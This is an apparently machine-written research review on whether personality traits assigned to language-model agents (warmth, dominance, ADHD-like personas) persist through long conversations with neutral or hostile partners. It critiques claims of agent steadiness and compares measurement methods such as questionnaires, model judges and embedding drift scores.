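# Do assigned personality traits in language-model agents hold through long conversations with hostile or emotional partners?

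## Assigned traits and the claim that agents keep them under pressure

A large language model is a system that learns from a great deal of text how to produce more of it. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to talk or act on someone's behalf. Agents answer customers, tutor students, play the part of patients and negotiate prices. The people who set them up usually assign them personality traits as well as a job. A shop may want a complaints agent that stays friendly, and a buyer may want one that stands firm. Researchers also assign traits when they need a simulated person with a known character. They all rely on the traits lasting until the conversation ends, even when the partner (the person or agent on the other side) shouts, insults or pleads.

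Much of the evidence that seems to show whether assigned traits last comes from models with no assigned traits.

### How an agent gets its trait

Operators usually give an agent a personality trait through the system prompt, their standing instructions that come before the conversation. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the system prompt as a way to provide context and instructions. One line is enough, such as "You are warm and patient, and you hold firm on price." A trait given this way is an assigned trait.

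A model with no assigned personality still has a default character, which comes from its training. If such a model turns curt after twenty insults, that is a finding about its default character. An instruction to be warm might have kept the same model friendly, or it might have made no difference. Finding out would require a test with the instruction in place.

An assigned trait is also only a specification of how an agent should behave. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students, defines a persona as what a model is instructed to express, and distinguishes whether that expression persists from whether it is accurate. An agent can play an irritable customer the same way for hours without closely resembling a real one.

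People notice how warm a model is set to be. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants interacted with a model set to minimal, medium or maximal warmth. Their ratings of its warmth rose by an estimated 1.75 scale points from minimal to medium, and by another 1.08 from medium to maximal. Raising the model's competence from minimal to medium also increased its warmth ratings, by 1.12 points, so changing one trait may also change how people perceive another.

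How long the setting lasts depends on how a model produces a reply. The model stores nothing between replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so the application adds each of the model's replies to the conversation and sends the full conversation with every request. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, the system prompt sits near the start of that input, ahead of the messages.

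So an agent's reply to the partner's nth message comes from a probability distribution of this form:

p(reply | S, P1, R1, P2, R2, …, Pn)

Here S is the system prompt, each P is a message from the partner, and each R is an earlier reply by the agent. The operator writes only S. If S is 200 words long and every message and reply is 100, S makes up two thirds of the input at the first reply, but only about 5% at the reply to the partner's twentieth message. This share does not measure the influence of S, and developers train models to give system prompts special weight. Still, the partner's words are input just as the instructions are, and there are soon far more of them.

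### Warmth and dominance as coordinates

Two schemes for describing traits recur in this research. The Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) is the most widely used trait model and describes personality in general. The interpersonal circumplex, which goes back to the psychologists Timothy Leary and Jerry Wiggins, covers only behaviour towards other people, which it maps on two dimensions, warmth and dominance. *Are Online Social Experiences Associated With General Interpersonal Problems?* places hostility at the cold end of the warmth dimension and submissiveness opposite dominance.

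A purchasing agent might be assigned a warmth of 80 and a dominance of 80, on scales from 0 to 100 with a midpoint of 50. Relative to the midpoint, its position is (+30, +30), at an angle of 45 degrees. This is the middle of the quadrant that *Distant and Distressed* labels warm-dominant. Such an agent asks how the supplier's week has been but won't change the delivery date.

The circumplex's principle of complementarity predicts that when two people interact, warmth invites warmth and dominance invites submission. *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions* specifies that each behaviour invites one with a similar amount of warmth and the opposite amount of dominance, so (w, d) invites (w, −d).

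A supplier who shouts orders at the purchasing agent is cold and dominant, say (−30, +30). The complementary reply is cold and submissive, (−30, −30), which conflicts with the agent's assigned warmth and dominance. A supplier who pleads is submissive and perhaps fairly warm, say (+20, −30). The complementary reply is then (+20, +30), almost exactly where the agent already stands. Complementarity alone would therefore make hostility a hard test of a warm, dominant agent and emotional appeals an easy one. But a plea can also work because the agent's instructions tell it to be considerate, and giving way is one way of being considerate.

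People tend toward complementarity, but their behaviour varies considerably. In *Are We on the Same Wavelength?*, Sadler, Ethier and colleagues (2009) had observers use a joystick to track the dominance and friendliness of 50 mixed-sex pairs from moment to moment. In most pairs, the partners' behaviour moved in shared cycles. *The Effects of Psychotherapist's and Clients' Interpersonal Behaviors* describes a rival view, that people are most satisfied with partners who resemble them, and calls the literature unclear on whether similarity or complementarity is better.

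Some evidence also suggests that people respond to agents this way. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026), 40 users tried to agree on an appointment with a virtual patient whose starting persona was dominant and uncooperative. The users at first became submissive, as the theory predicts. When repeated scheduling conflicts made them frustrated and more assertive, the patient sometimes became dominant again instead of yielding. The patient was designed to change with the user, so the study provides little evidence about whether a fixed trait would have held.

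### The case for steady agents

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that agents keep their assigned traits better than people do. They want to use agents to test theories of negotiation. An experimenter would set the agents' warmth and dominance, have thousands of them bargain, and see which settings work best for which purpose. Vaccaro and Curhan are most interested in agents that are both warm and dominant, because many negotiation theories recommend this combination and few people can sustain it.

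They build on *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a competition that they ran with three colleagues, in which participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Over more than 180,000 negotiations, warmth went with better outcomes on all the main measures, and dominance was especially useful for claiming a larger share. Those are associations. The new method needs something stronger, a trait that stays where the experimenter put it. Vaccaro and Curhan's argument that agents supply this has four steps:

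- Human negotiators shift with their counterpart's behaviour, with fatigue and with emotion.
- AI agents do not have these emotional or cognitive limitations.
- Agents can therefore remain warm when they face hostility, and dominant when they face emotional appeals.
- Nothing spills over either: an agent that has just dealt with a hostile counterpart starts its next negotiation with its original profile.

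The passage first claims that agents can "better maintain" their profile than people can and are "less affected" by the counterpart. An agent could drift a lot and still fit this claim, as long as people drift more. The sentence about hostility and emotional appeals makes a stronger claim, because it doesn't compare agents with people.

Vaccaro and Curhan also recommend using questionnaires, human ratings and transcript analysis to check how well agents keep their personas with different counterparts. Their limitations section warns that results may vary between models, and that an increase in warmth from 60 to 70 may not equal one from 70 to 80. They do not list drift under pressure as a limitation.

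### What the lack of fatigue leaves open

Agents do not tire as human volunteers do, which is an advantage for experimenters. The same fixed parameters produce the first reply and the fortieth, and four hours of abuse do not change them.

An agent can stop showing its assigned traits during a conversation even though the model does not change, because its input does. By the fortieth reply, the input holds forty messages from an angry supplier, and a fixed function can give a different output for a different input. Models also learn from human writing, in which an insult often draws a retort or an apology, and they can reproduce either pattern whether or not they feel anything. The agent's own words add to the effect, because a curt reply on turn 12 is part of the input on turn 14 (a turn is one message by one side).

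The argument needs evidence that the assigned trait affects the agent's replies more than the partner's text does. Whether it does will depend on the model, the prompt and the partner, and nobody can infer this from a list of things that agents lack.

Vaccaro and Curhan also cite complementarity as a reason to pair agents of every profile with one another, which is in some tension with the assumption that agents keep their profiles. If warmth invites warmth between agents too, then coldness presumably invites coldness, and a warm agent paired with a cold one may no longer be warm by the end of the experiment. The experimenter would then attribute the result to a profile the agent had already lost. The design avoids this problem if complementarity means only the fit between two fixed profiles, but then someone has to test whether the profiles stay fixed.

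For the sentence on hostility and emotional appeals, they cite only a conference abstract on the stability of personas by Jana Gonnermann-Müller and four co-authors. The same five people describe their procedure in a longer paper, *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). The agent talked with a neutral partner instructed to listen without judgement and ask simple questions. The personas differed in their level of ADHD symptoms and had no setting for warmth or dominance. The experiment can show how the length of a conversation affects a persona, but it cannot support a claim about hostility or emotional appeals because the agent faced neither.

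### How far human negotiators shift

The claim is comparative, so it also needs a human baseline. Vaccaro and Curhan cite three studies for this baseline, but two of them found more mixed results than the sentence citing them suggests.

In *The effects of self-emotion, counterpart emotion, and counterpart behavior on negotiator behavior*, Butt, Choi and Jaeger (2005) had 322 business students and managers in Pakistan negotiate in 161 pairs, one as a personnel manager and the other as a job applicant. Afterwards, each person rated their own behaviour and their partner's emotions and behaviour. Negotiators who had been angrier beforehand reported more dominating behaviour, such as putting pressure on the partner (a coefficient of 0.20). Those who rated their partner as more dominating reported both more dominating behaviour (0.28) and more yielding (0.20) themselves. Once the model included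 the partner's behaviour, the partner's anger predicted neither.

The 0.28 is what remains after the statistical model controls for the negotiator's own pride, gratitude, guilt and anger. Part of the human response to a domineering partner therefore does not seem to depend on the negotiator's emotions, and may instead come from tactics or reciprocity. An agent with no emotions might well show that part of the response too, so a lack of emotions is not enough to conclude that an agent won't shift.

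Butt and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in behaviour lay between pairs, which measures how alike partners were. The share was 28.7% for integrating (sharing information and solving problems together), 13.3% for dominating and under 1% for yielding. They conclude that yielding was an individual choice, which seems too strong. The measure detects resemblance, and partners do not resemble each other when one dominates and the other yields. Their own coefficient of 0.20 also links yielding to the partner's conduct.

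The study has larger limits as evidence that behaviour shifts. Each person described both sides' behaviour in one questionnaire at the end, which tends to inflate the links between the two. The study included no measure of fatigue or of change during the negotiation. The joystick recordings by Sadler and colleagues are better evidence that people adjust their behaviour to their partner's from moment to moment.

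Evidence from people who bargained with several partners in turn fits the argument less well. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) put negotiators in groups of four, had each of them bargain with each of the others, and coded their behaviour. This design separates how a person behaves with everyone from the behaviour a partner draws out of everyone. They found "extensive" consistency in negotiators' own behaviour, and only moderate effects of the partner and of reciprocity. This is some of the better evidence that people stay much the same from one partner to the next. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a study of twins, *On the Relative Importance of Individual-Level Characteristics and Dyadic Interaction Effects* (2018), for the point that outcomes depend on the particular pairing as well as on the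 individuals, but a pairing can change the price agreed without changing how either person behaves.

People, then, are largely consistent but bend somewhat towards or away from their partner. This leaves agents less room to improve on people than the article implies. Vaccaro and Curhan do not report a direct comparison, which would give people and agents the same instructions and the same hostile partner, and measure both in the same way.

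### Starting the next negotiation clean

People do carry the effects of one negotiation into the next. After a first bargaining task, Butt and colleagues randomly assigned participants different feedback. Those told that they had failed because of their counterpart rated their anger at 2.52 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.61 to 1.87 in the other groups, and carried that anger into the second task. In *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, earlier profitable or unprofitable dealings shifted people's feelings, motives and opening positions.

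An agent can avoid all of this if the application starts a new conversation with only the system prompt. The earlier quarrel is then not in the input and cannot affect the reply. This is the strongest part of Vaccaro and Curhan's argument, and it follows directly from statelessness.

Whoever builds the application chooses whether this condition holds. Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to store the history themselves and select what to pass back with each call, either recent messages or a summary. A commercial agent that deals with the same supplier every month will probably have some such record, since it would otherwise have no access to what the two sides agreed. A note that the supplier "was abusive in March" is then part of the input in April. Vaccaro and Curhan's own research programme includes repeated encounters, to study whether warmth becomes beneficial as trust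 builds over the rounds. Trust can build between two agents only if something carries over from earlier encounters, and the record that carries it over can also preserve a grievance.

### Four ways for a trait to change

Drift is any change in how an agent expresses a trait during one conversation. The purchasing agent at (+30, +30) could drift in several ways, which have different causes and need different remedies.

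An agent's assigned traits could weaken towards the model's default character, which is called attenuation. If an agent is assigned to be friendly and firm, and the model's default is friendly and accommodating, the agent will lose its firmness long before its friendliness. An observer who looked only at friendliness would think the assignment had held, even though the friendliness came from the model's default.

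The agent could also take on the supplier's role, tone or mood (convergence), for example by answering sarcasm with sarcasm or beginning to argue the supplier's side of the contract. Giving way to a domineering supplier is hard to classify, because it makes the agent less like the supplier in dominance and, if the model is accommodating by default, looks the same as attenuation.

Loss of composure refers to replies that show distress, self-abasement or hostility in return, such as a long string of apologies for being useless. The term describes only the text, not any inner feeling. A hostile reply to a hostile partner can also count as convergence.

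Withdrawal means stepping back from the task or the conversation, with or without an offer to resume. The agent may be polite in every message until it declines to continue. Whether this is a failure depends on the operator, who may have wanted the agent to continue no matter what, or may be glad that it ended a conversation full of threats.

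## How to tell whether a trait has held

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent forty turns with an angry supplier, and its operator wants to know whether it is still warm. The operator could give the agent a questionnaire, have someone rate its messages, count certain words in them, run a trained classifier on them, or measure how much the agent's description of itself has changed. These methods disagree often enough that the answer can depend on which one the operator uses.

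### Asking the agent

A self-report consists of the agent's answers to a personality questionnaire. It is easy to collect, and psychologists have decades of human data on the same questions. But the system prompt is still part of the input when the agent answers, so an agent instructed "you are warm" can agree that it is considerate even if its last message to the supplier was not.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that instructing a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on its sycophancy (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, repeated the dilemma with an opposing opinion from the user, and recorded whether the model switched its answer. An agreeable person needn't change sides on a moral dilemma,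 so this is weaker evidence of a gap between self-report and behavior than it looks. Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models narrow questions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people (an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty). When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

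Giving an agent a personality questionnaire during a conversation may change its later behavior, which complicates tests for drift. The model's answers become part of its input, and it tends to act in keeping with them, so a questionnaire at turn 20 may prompt the agent to be warm at turn 21. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, the experimenters avoided this by copying the conversation at each checkpoint, giving the questionnaire in the copy, and continuing the original.

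Self-reports are no better as a measure of default character. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about behavior specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and asked every model each one 30 times. The answers were very consistent, but they had almost no relation to how 151 people rated the models' actual replies (an average correlation of 0.09). For caution, the quality that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

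A steady self-report shows that the agent can still describe its assigned trait on request. The supplier never sees the questionnaire.

### Rating and counting what the agent wrote

An observer rating is a score that a human or a model judge gives to the agent's messages. It comes closer to what the operator cares about, but it depends on which messages the judge reads. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues first had judges rate everything the agent had written so far, then in a later study had them rate only the latest three exchanges. If an agent's warmth is 80 for the first twelve turns and 50 for the last six, a judge who averages over the whole transcript will give it 70, while one who reads only the last six turns will give it 50.

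The agent also needs an occasion to show the trait. An agent that spends ten turns confirming delivery dates has few chances to show warmth, so its warmth rating may fall even if the agent hasn't changed. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, ratings of the assigned trait hardly declined when the partner's fixed questions kept returning to situations that bring the trait out.

Counting words can measure a trait without a judge. The usual program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, counts the words in a text that belong to categories such as anger or positive emotion. It ignores context, so "Great, another delay" counts as positive. Word lists also need to be checked against human ratings. Contreras dropped a list of refusal phrases because people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded.

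A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to predict a trait from a passage. It picks up more than single words but, like a word count, it may not take the situation into account. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applied word counts, a classifier and a model judge to the same dialogues in four settings. By word count, agents with an agreeable persona used about twice as much positive language as disagreeable ones in every setting. The classifier and the judge both showed that differences between high and low traits shrank in a negotiation, which the word counts did not show.

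### Measuring the distance between answers

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a framework for generating conversations between agents with personas, use embeddings to measure drift. They put three questions to the agent before the conversation and repeat them at set turns. The questions ask what values guide its decisions "in this situation", how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. Each question goes out in a separate call, so the answers never enter the conversation. The drift score at turn t is

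Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer to the same question at turn t, and E turns an answer into its embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer scores 0. The highest possible score is 2. Luo and Laban plot the score against the turns and take the area under the curve as the total drift.

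Very different conversations can have the same area under the score curve. Suppose one agent scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 at turns 0, 5, 10 and 15, and another scores 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The area is 2.0 for both, but only the second agent returns to its starting score.

The score also ignores the direction of change, so becoming warmer counts the same as becoming equally colder. It measures change from the agent's own first answer rather than from the operator's instruction, so an agent that never took on the trait can score a perfect 0. And because the question is about "this situation", the agent may answer differently whenever the situation changes.

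The most serious gap is that the answers are another kind of self-report, and the calculation leaves out the agent's tone and conduct towards the supplier. An agent may say at turn 15 that it copes with stress by staying calm and listening, and then send the supplier three curt lines.

### Comparing agents with one another

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) borrowed two measures from the study of how people's values develop, and both can be applied to traits. Here, x(i, v, c) is the score of agent i on value v in context c.

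- Rank-order stability is the correlation, across agents, between x(i, v, c) and x(i, v, c′) for one value v. It is high if the agents that score highest on benevolence in one context also do so in another.
- Ipsative stability is the correlation, across values, between x(i, v, c) and x(i, v, c′) for one agent i. It is high if an agent that puts tradition above benevolence in one context also does so in another.

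Kovač and colleagues had models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books. Each character chatted with a second copy of the model about a topic such as chess or grammar, then answered a questionnaire on values, and the researchers compared the answers across topics. They measured whether the characters kept their order relative to one another on each value (rank-order stability) and whether each character kept its own order of values (ipsative stability). For Mixtral, the most stable model in this test, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.15 after 43, while ipsative stability stayed high. So each character still had a stable order of values, but that order was increasingly the same for all of them. Researchers who measured only ipsative stability would have concluded that the personas were holding.

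The models are long out of date and the scores are self-reports, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The definitions are still useful, but a study needs to report the scores as well as rank-order stability, because correlations ignore both the average level and the size of the gaps. If three agents start with warmth scores of 80, 60 and 40 and end with 62, 60 and 58, their rank-order stability is a perfect 1, although they have become almost indistinguishable. It is also 1 if all three lose 20 points.

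### Scores that move with the situation

Questionnaire scores can shift without any conversation. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a Big Five questionnaire before and after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had gone through one of six life events, such as losing a job. GPT-4o-mini, with no assigned personality, scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism after being told it had gone through a divorce, on scales that go up to 60.

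Yu and colleagues then repeated this with assigned trait levels. After the divorce, extraversion scores fell by 3.3 points in the high setting and rose by 0.7 in the low one. Neuroticism scores fell by 2.7 in the high setting and rose by up to 6.2 in the low one. These changes narrowed the gap between the high and low settings from about 32 points to 28 on extraversion, and from about 42 to 33 on neuroticism. The scores moved mostly towards the middle, but most of the assigned difference remained. Some of this shift may be an effect of the scale, since an agent near one end has more room to move inwards than outwards.

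The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so part of the change is compliance. The models also had no partner, and a sentence about a divorce puts much less pressure on an agent than forty hostile messages. Still, the benchmark shows a problem for any test with a real partner. If an agent scores as more anxious after an argument, it may have lost its calm persona, or it may be answering as a calm person would after one.

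### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, judges rate an agent's warmth from 0 to 100 at the start of a conversation and again after 40 turns.

| Agent | Partner | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to be warm | Neutral | 78 | 70 | −8 |
| Assigned to be warm | Hostile | 78 | 55 | −23 |
| No assigned trait | Hostile | 60 | 52 | −8 |

The agent's score falls from 78 to 70 in the neutral conversation, so the effect of length is a loss of 8 points. In the hostile conversation, which is just as long, the score falls 23 points to 55, so hostility accounts for the other 15. The effect of the instruction is the difference in score between agents with and without it, which shrinks from 18 points (78 − 60) at the start to 3 points (55 − 52) at the end of the hostile conversation.

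A researcher needs the conditions in both the second and third rows to find that the instruction lost five sixths of its effect. With only the second, they would attribute all 23 points to hostility, and with only the third, they would see a mild fall of 8 points and might call the model robust.

The table has no row for an agent with no assigned trait and a neutral partner, so we can't tell how much of the drop in the instruction's effect is due to the length of the conversation and how much is due to hostility. If that agent stays at 60, the instruction still adds 70 − 60 = 10 points at the end of a neutral conversation. Length has then reduced the original 18-point effect by 8 points, and hostility by another 7. If the agent instead falls to 52, as it does with the hostile partner, the instruction still adds 70 − 52 = 18 points after a neutral conversation, and the whole 15-point loss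 is due to hostility.

A valid test compares agents with and without the assigned trait, each with both a neutral and a hostile partner. Adding an agent with the opposite trait helps distinguish a fading trait from a general effect of the partner. If assigned traits fade, a warm agent becomes colder and a cold agent becomes warmer as both move towards the default character, whereas a partner who makes every agent colder lowers the warmth of both.

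The partners should differ only in tone. If the hostile supplier also writes longer messages or makes tougher demands, the −15 includes the effect of those. A fixed script keeps the partners comparable, but it continues the insults however well the agent responds. A live partner reacts to the agent, which is more realistic, but after a few turns each agent is in a different conversation. Both are worth running. The starting score also has to be measured before the first insult, because a single insult may change a reply.

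Agents that end conversations early can also distort the average ratings. If the agents most affected by their partners leave at turn 25, the ratings at turn 40 cover only the less affected ones. A study should report how many conversations ended early and compare the remaining conversations over the same turns.

### What agreement between judges shows

Few researchers can pay people to read thousands of transcripts, so most use language models as judges and often report how closely several judges agree. Agreement shows that the ratings are consistent, but the judges may share a mistake, such as treating long replies as warm ones.

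Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues make this point about their own three model judges. They also had five psychologists rate 20 texts, and the average human and model ratings agreed almost perfectly (0.95, where 1 is complete agreement). But those texts were one-off descriptions of a working day, not conversations. In the conversations, agreement among the model judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

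This fall does not have to mean that the judges got worse. The statistic they used, an intraclass correlation, is roughly

V / (V + E)

where V is how much the texts really differ and E is the judges' error. If E is 10 and V drops from 50 to 22, the statistic drops from 0.83 to 0.69 with judges who are exactly as accurate as before. Personas that fade towards one another would have this effect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar warning about another reliability statistic. It came out at 0.52 for a set of responses, and a scorer that never made a mistake would have got 0.52 as well.

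A better test is to edit the text and see whether the verdict changes when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to seven model judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit didn't change the right answer, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When human annotators agreed that an edit did change the right answer, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made its wording stronger.

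Chen and colleagues did not test judgements of personality. But if judges are also poor at noticing changes of degree in warmth, they could miss a fall from 78 to 70, and a drifting agent would look steady. Researchers can easily check this by rewriting one of the agent's replies to be colder with the same content, and then changing only the delivery date. The colder wording should lower the warmth rating, while the new date should have no effect on it.

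Model judges may also share biases with the models they rate. On Contreras's scale for how much a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras calls this result suggestive, since it is based on 25 models and one borderline statistical test. If it holds up, a researcher who validates a questionnaire against model judges may only be confirming a bias that the judges share with the models they rate.

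Model judges seem to do better on simple questions, such as whether an agent has started giving the advice it came to ask for, than on harder ones, such as how warm it is from 0 to 100. Luo and Laban used a model to judge whether either agent in a conversation had slipped into its partner's role. People had also flagged about 97% of the cases the model flagged, and the model missed about 14% of the cases people flagged.

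### Failure or normal adaptation

People can disagree about what even a well-controlled test shows. Whole Trait Theory, which builds on work by the psychologist William Fleeson, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable average, so a talkative person can still be quiet at a funeral. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people typically account for only 20 to 40% of the variation that Fleeson measured in Big Five behaviour. An agent that was equally warm at every moment would therefore imitate a person poorly.

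Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret their results this way. They argue that the changes between settings were coherent adjustments to each task's goals and mood, but accept that it has yet to be shown whether these adjustments are adaptive in the way human changes are. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) adds that social norms and task demands can lead people with different traits to the same choice. For example, a warm buyer and a cold one may both refuse to pay for goods that never arrived.

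*Personas Are Not People* (2026), however, describes a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variation was within individual people rather than between them, and models with persona prompts failed to track changes in context. If this is typical, agents vary for different reasons than people do.

Whole Trait Theory also assumes a stable average, so it gives little support for saying that an agent has kept its trait if it keeps getting colder. Someone who snaps at a rude caller is usually friendly again with the next one. An agent whose warmth falls from 78 to 55 and stays there is no longer varying around 78. To distinguish drift from the temporary variation the theory describes, a test can have the partner calm down for the last ten turns and check whether the agent's warmth returns.

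A workable criterion has to cover both whether the agent still shows the trait the operator asked for and whether the differences between assigned traits survive. The surviving difference can be measured by dividing the gap between two assignments at the end by the gap at the start. In the worked example, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 3, so 17% remains. In *PTCBench*, about 88% of the gap between high and low settings remained for extraversion after the described divorce, and 79% for neuroticism. By this measure, the assigned traits mostly held in *PTCBench* but not in the worked example.

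Now suppose the warm agent had gone from 78 to 60 with the hostile supplier, and the agent with no assigned trait from 60 to 42. Both have cooled by 18 points, so the instruction still makes the same 18-point difference between them. A researcher who wants a realistic simulated customer could reasonably call this adaptation, while a shop that needs its complaints agent to stay above 65 would rightly call it a failure.

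If both agents finish at 70 instead, the shop has the friendly service it wanted, but that friendliness comes from the model's default character, and the shop could lose it by switching to a model that is less friendly by default.

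## Loss of the trait in long conversations with a neutral partner

An agent can lose an assigned trait even with a neutral partner, so this loss is the baseline for any test of how a hostile partner affects the trait.

### Eighteen turns about a working day

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked seven models to describe a typical workday. A second model, the neutral partner, then kept the conversation going for 18 turns with brief, open questions. The agent's instructions described an adult with many, some or few symptoms of ADHD, in one of three wordings, or gave no persona. At turns 6, 12 and 18 of the 1,370 conversations, the agent filled in a clinical ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three model judges filled in the version for observers. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

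The agents' self-reports barely changed while the judges' ratings fell, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the decline. Agents with the high-symptom persona gave themselves 28.2 points at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, and those with the moderate persona stayed at 16.8. The judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 15.3 and then 14.0 for the high-symptom persona, and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one.

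The high-symptom agents still showed most of their persona at the end. Agents with no persona scored 1.4 at turn 6 and 1.8 at turn 18, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 16.1 points to 12.2, or 76% of its earlier size. The standard deviation of the high-symptom ratings rose from 2.5 to 3.9, so some agents lost far more of the persona than average and others lost hardly any.

The models differed a good deal, as these observer ratings show.

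| Model | High persona, turn 6 | High persona, turn 18 | No persona, turn 6 | No persona, turn 18 | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.7 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 78% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.1 | 12.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 71% |
| GPT 5.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 70% |
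| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 69% |

GPT 5.1 lost the most, 5.5 points. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues call Claude the most stable, with a loss of 1.6 points, but their detailed results show a slightly smaller loss for Gemini, 1.3 points.

Claude looks less exceptional once we account for its default character. With no persona, its ratings more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.5. The gap between Claude with the high persona and Claude with none therefore shrank by 4.0 points, nearly as much as the 4.5-point drop for GPT 5.1. Claude still seemed distractible at turn 18, but it would have seemed somewhat distractible without the instruction. There were only 20 conversations per model with no persona (14 for Grok), so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

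The loss also depended on how the prompt was worded. High-symptom agents lost 4.0 points when the prompt described the trait in prose and 2.7 when it gave numbers, such as an inattention of 6 out of 7. Moderate-symptom agents also lost least with the numerical prompt, but their ratings under it started much lower. This is mildly encouraging for Vaccaro and Curhan, who also set warmth and dominance with numbers.

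### What the judges could and could not see

The judges rated everything the agent had written so far, which may hide part of the late decline. If they averaged over the text, and each third of the conversation was about equally long, an overall rating of 15.3 at turn 12 would imply 13.1 for the second third, because (17.5 + 13.1) / 2 = 15.3. A rating of 14.0 at turn 18 would imply 11.4 for the last third. The agents would then have fallen from 17.5 in the first third to 11.4 in the last, a drop of 6.1 points instead of the 3.5 that the ratings show.

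The judges may not have averaged across the text. If they counted a symptom as soon as it appeared anywhere, extra text could only raise the score, and the observed fall would be even harder to explain without a real change. Or they may have applied different standards to longer texts, one of the alternative explanations that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer.

A follow-up by much the same group avoids this problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had judges rate only the four most recent messages at each checkpoint, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The agent played a student with moderate or high ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both newer than any model in the first study. The personas drifted again, and none of the five kinds of reminder the researchers tried stopped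 the drift completely. So judges' averaging over long transcripts does not fully explain the decline, which also occurs in newer models.

Neither study rules out that the agents had fewer opportunities to show the trait later, as when a conversation moves from missed deadlines to dinner plans. A neutral partner who never asks for anything may reduce those opportunities further. In the study of simulated students, the partner kept creating opportunities and the ratings hardly declined, which suggests that the lack of them explains a fair part of the loss.

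ADHD symptoms are also an odd stand-in for warmth or dominance. Someone can lose track of a story no matter who is listening, but warmth and dominance are ways of treating the listener, so the partner's behaviour may affect them more. The ADHD persona may also fade faster than average because it requires a model to be forgetful and disorganised, which is nearly the opposite of what developers train it to be.

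### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Few real conversations run past a hundred exchanges, but a test that long makes slow changes easier to see. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in the role even if the user challenged it.

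Asking hundreds of test questions at many points in many long conversations would cost too much, so the researchers used a shortcut they call dialogue conditioning:

1. They generated conversations of 102 rounds for each model and character, and for each model with no character. The user's side came from a fixed list. In one kind of conversation it was an interview ("What is your favorite book or author?"), and in the other a string of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread.
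2. They cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no rounds at all to the full length.
3. They placed each of these openings in front of a test question, so that the model answered it as the next message in the conversation.
4. They scored the answers and compared them across openings. The question stays the same, so a change in the answers comes from the conversation before it.

One set of test questions measured the Big Five. Unlike the items in Gonnermann-Müller's questionnaire, these questions were open-ended, and a separate judge model scored how the agent answered. The method therefore falls somewhere between a self-report and an observer rating. This may explain why these scores drifted but the ADHD self-reports did not, because an agent can pick the right number on a form and still describe itself in a voice that no longer fits the character.

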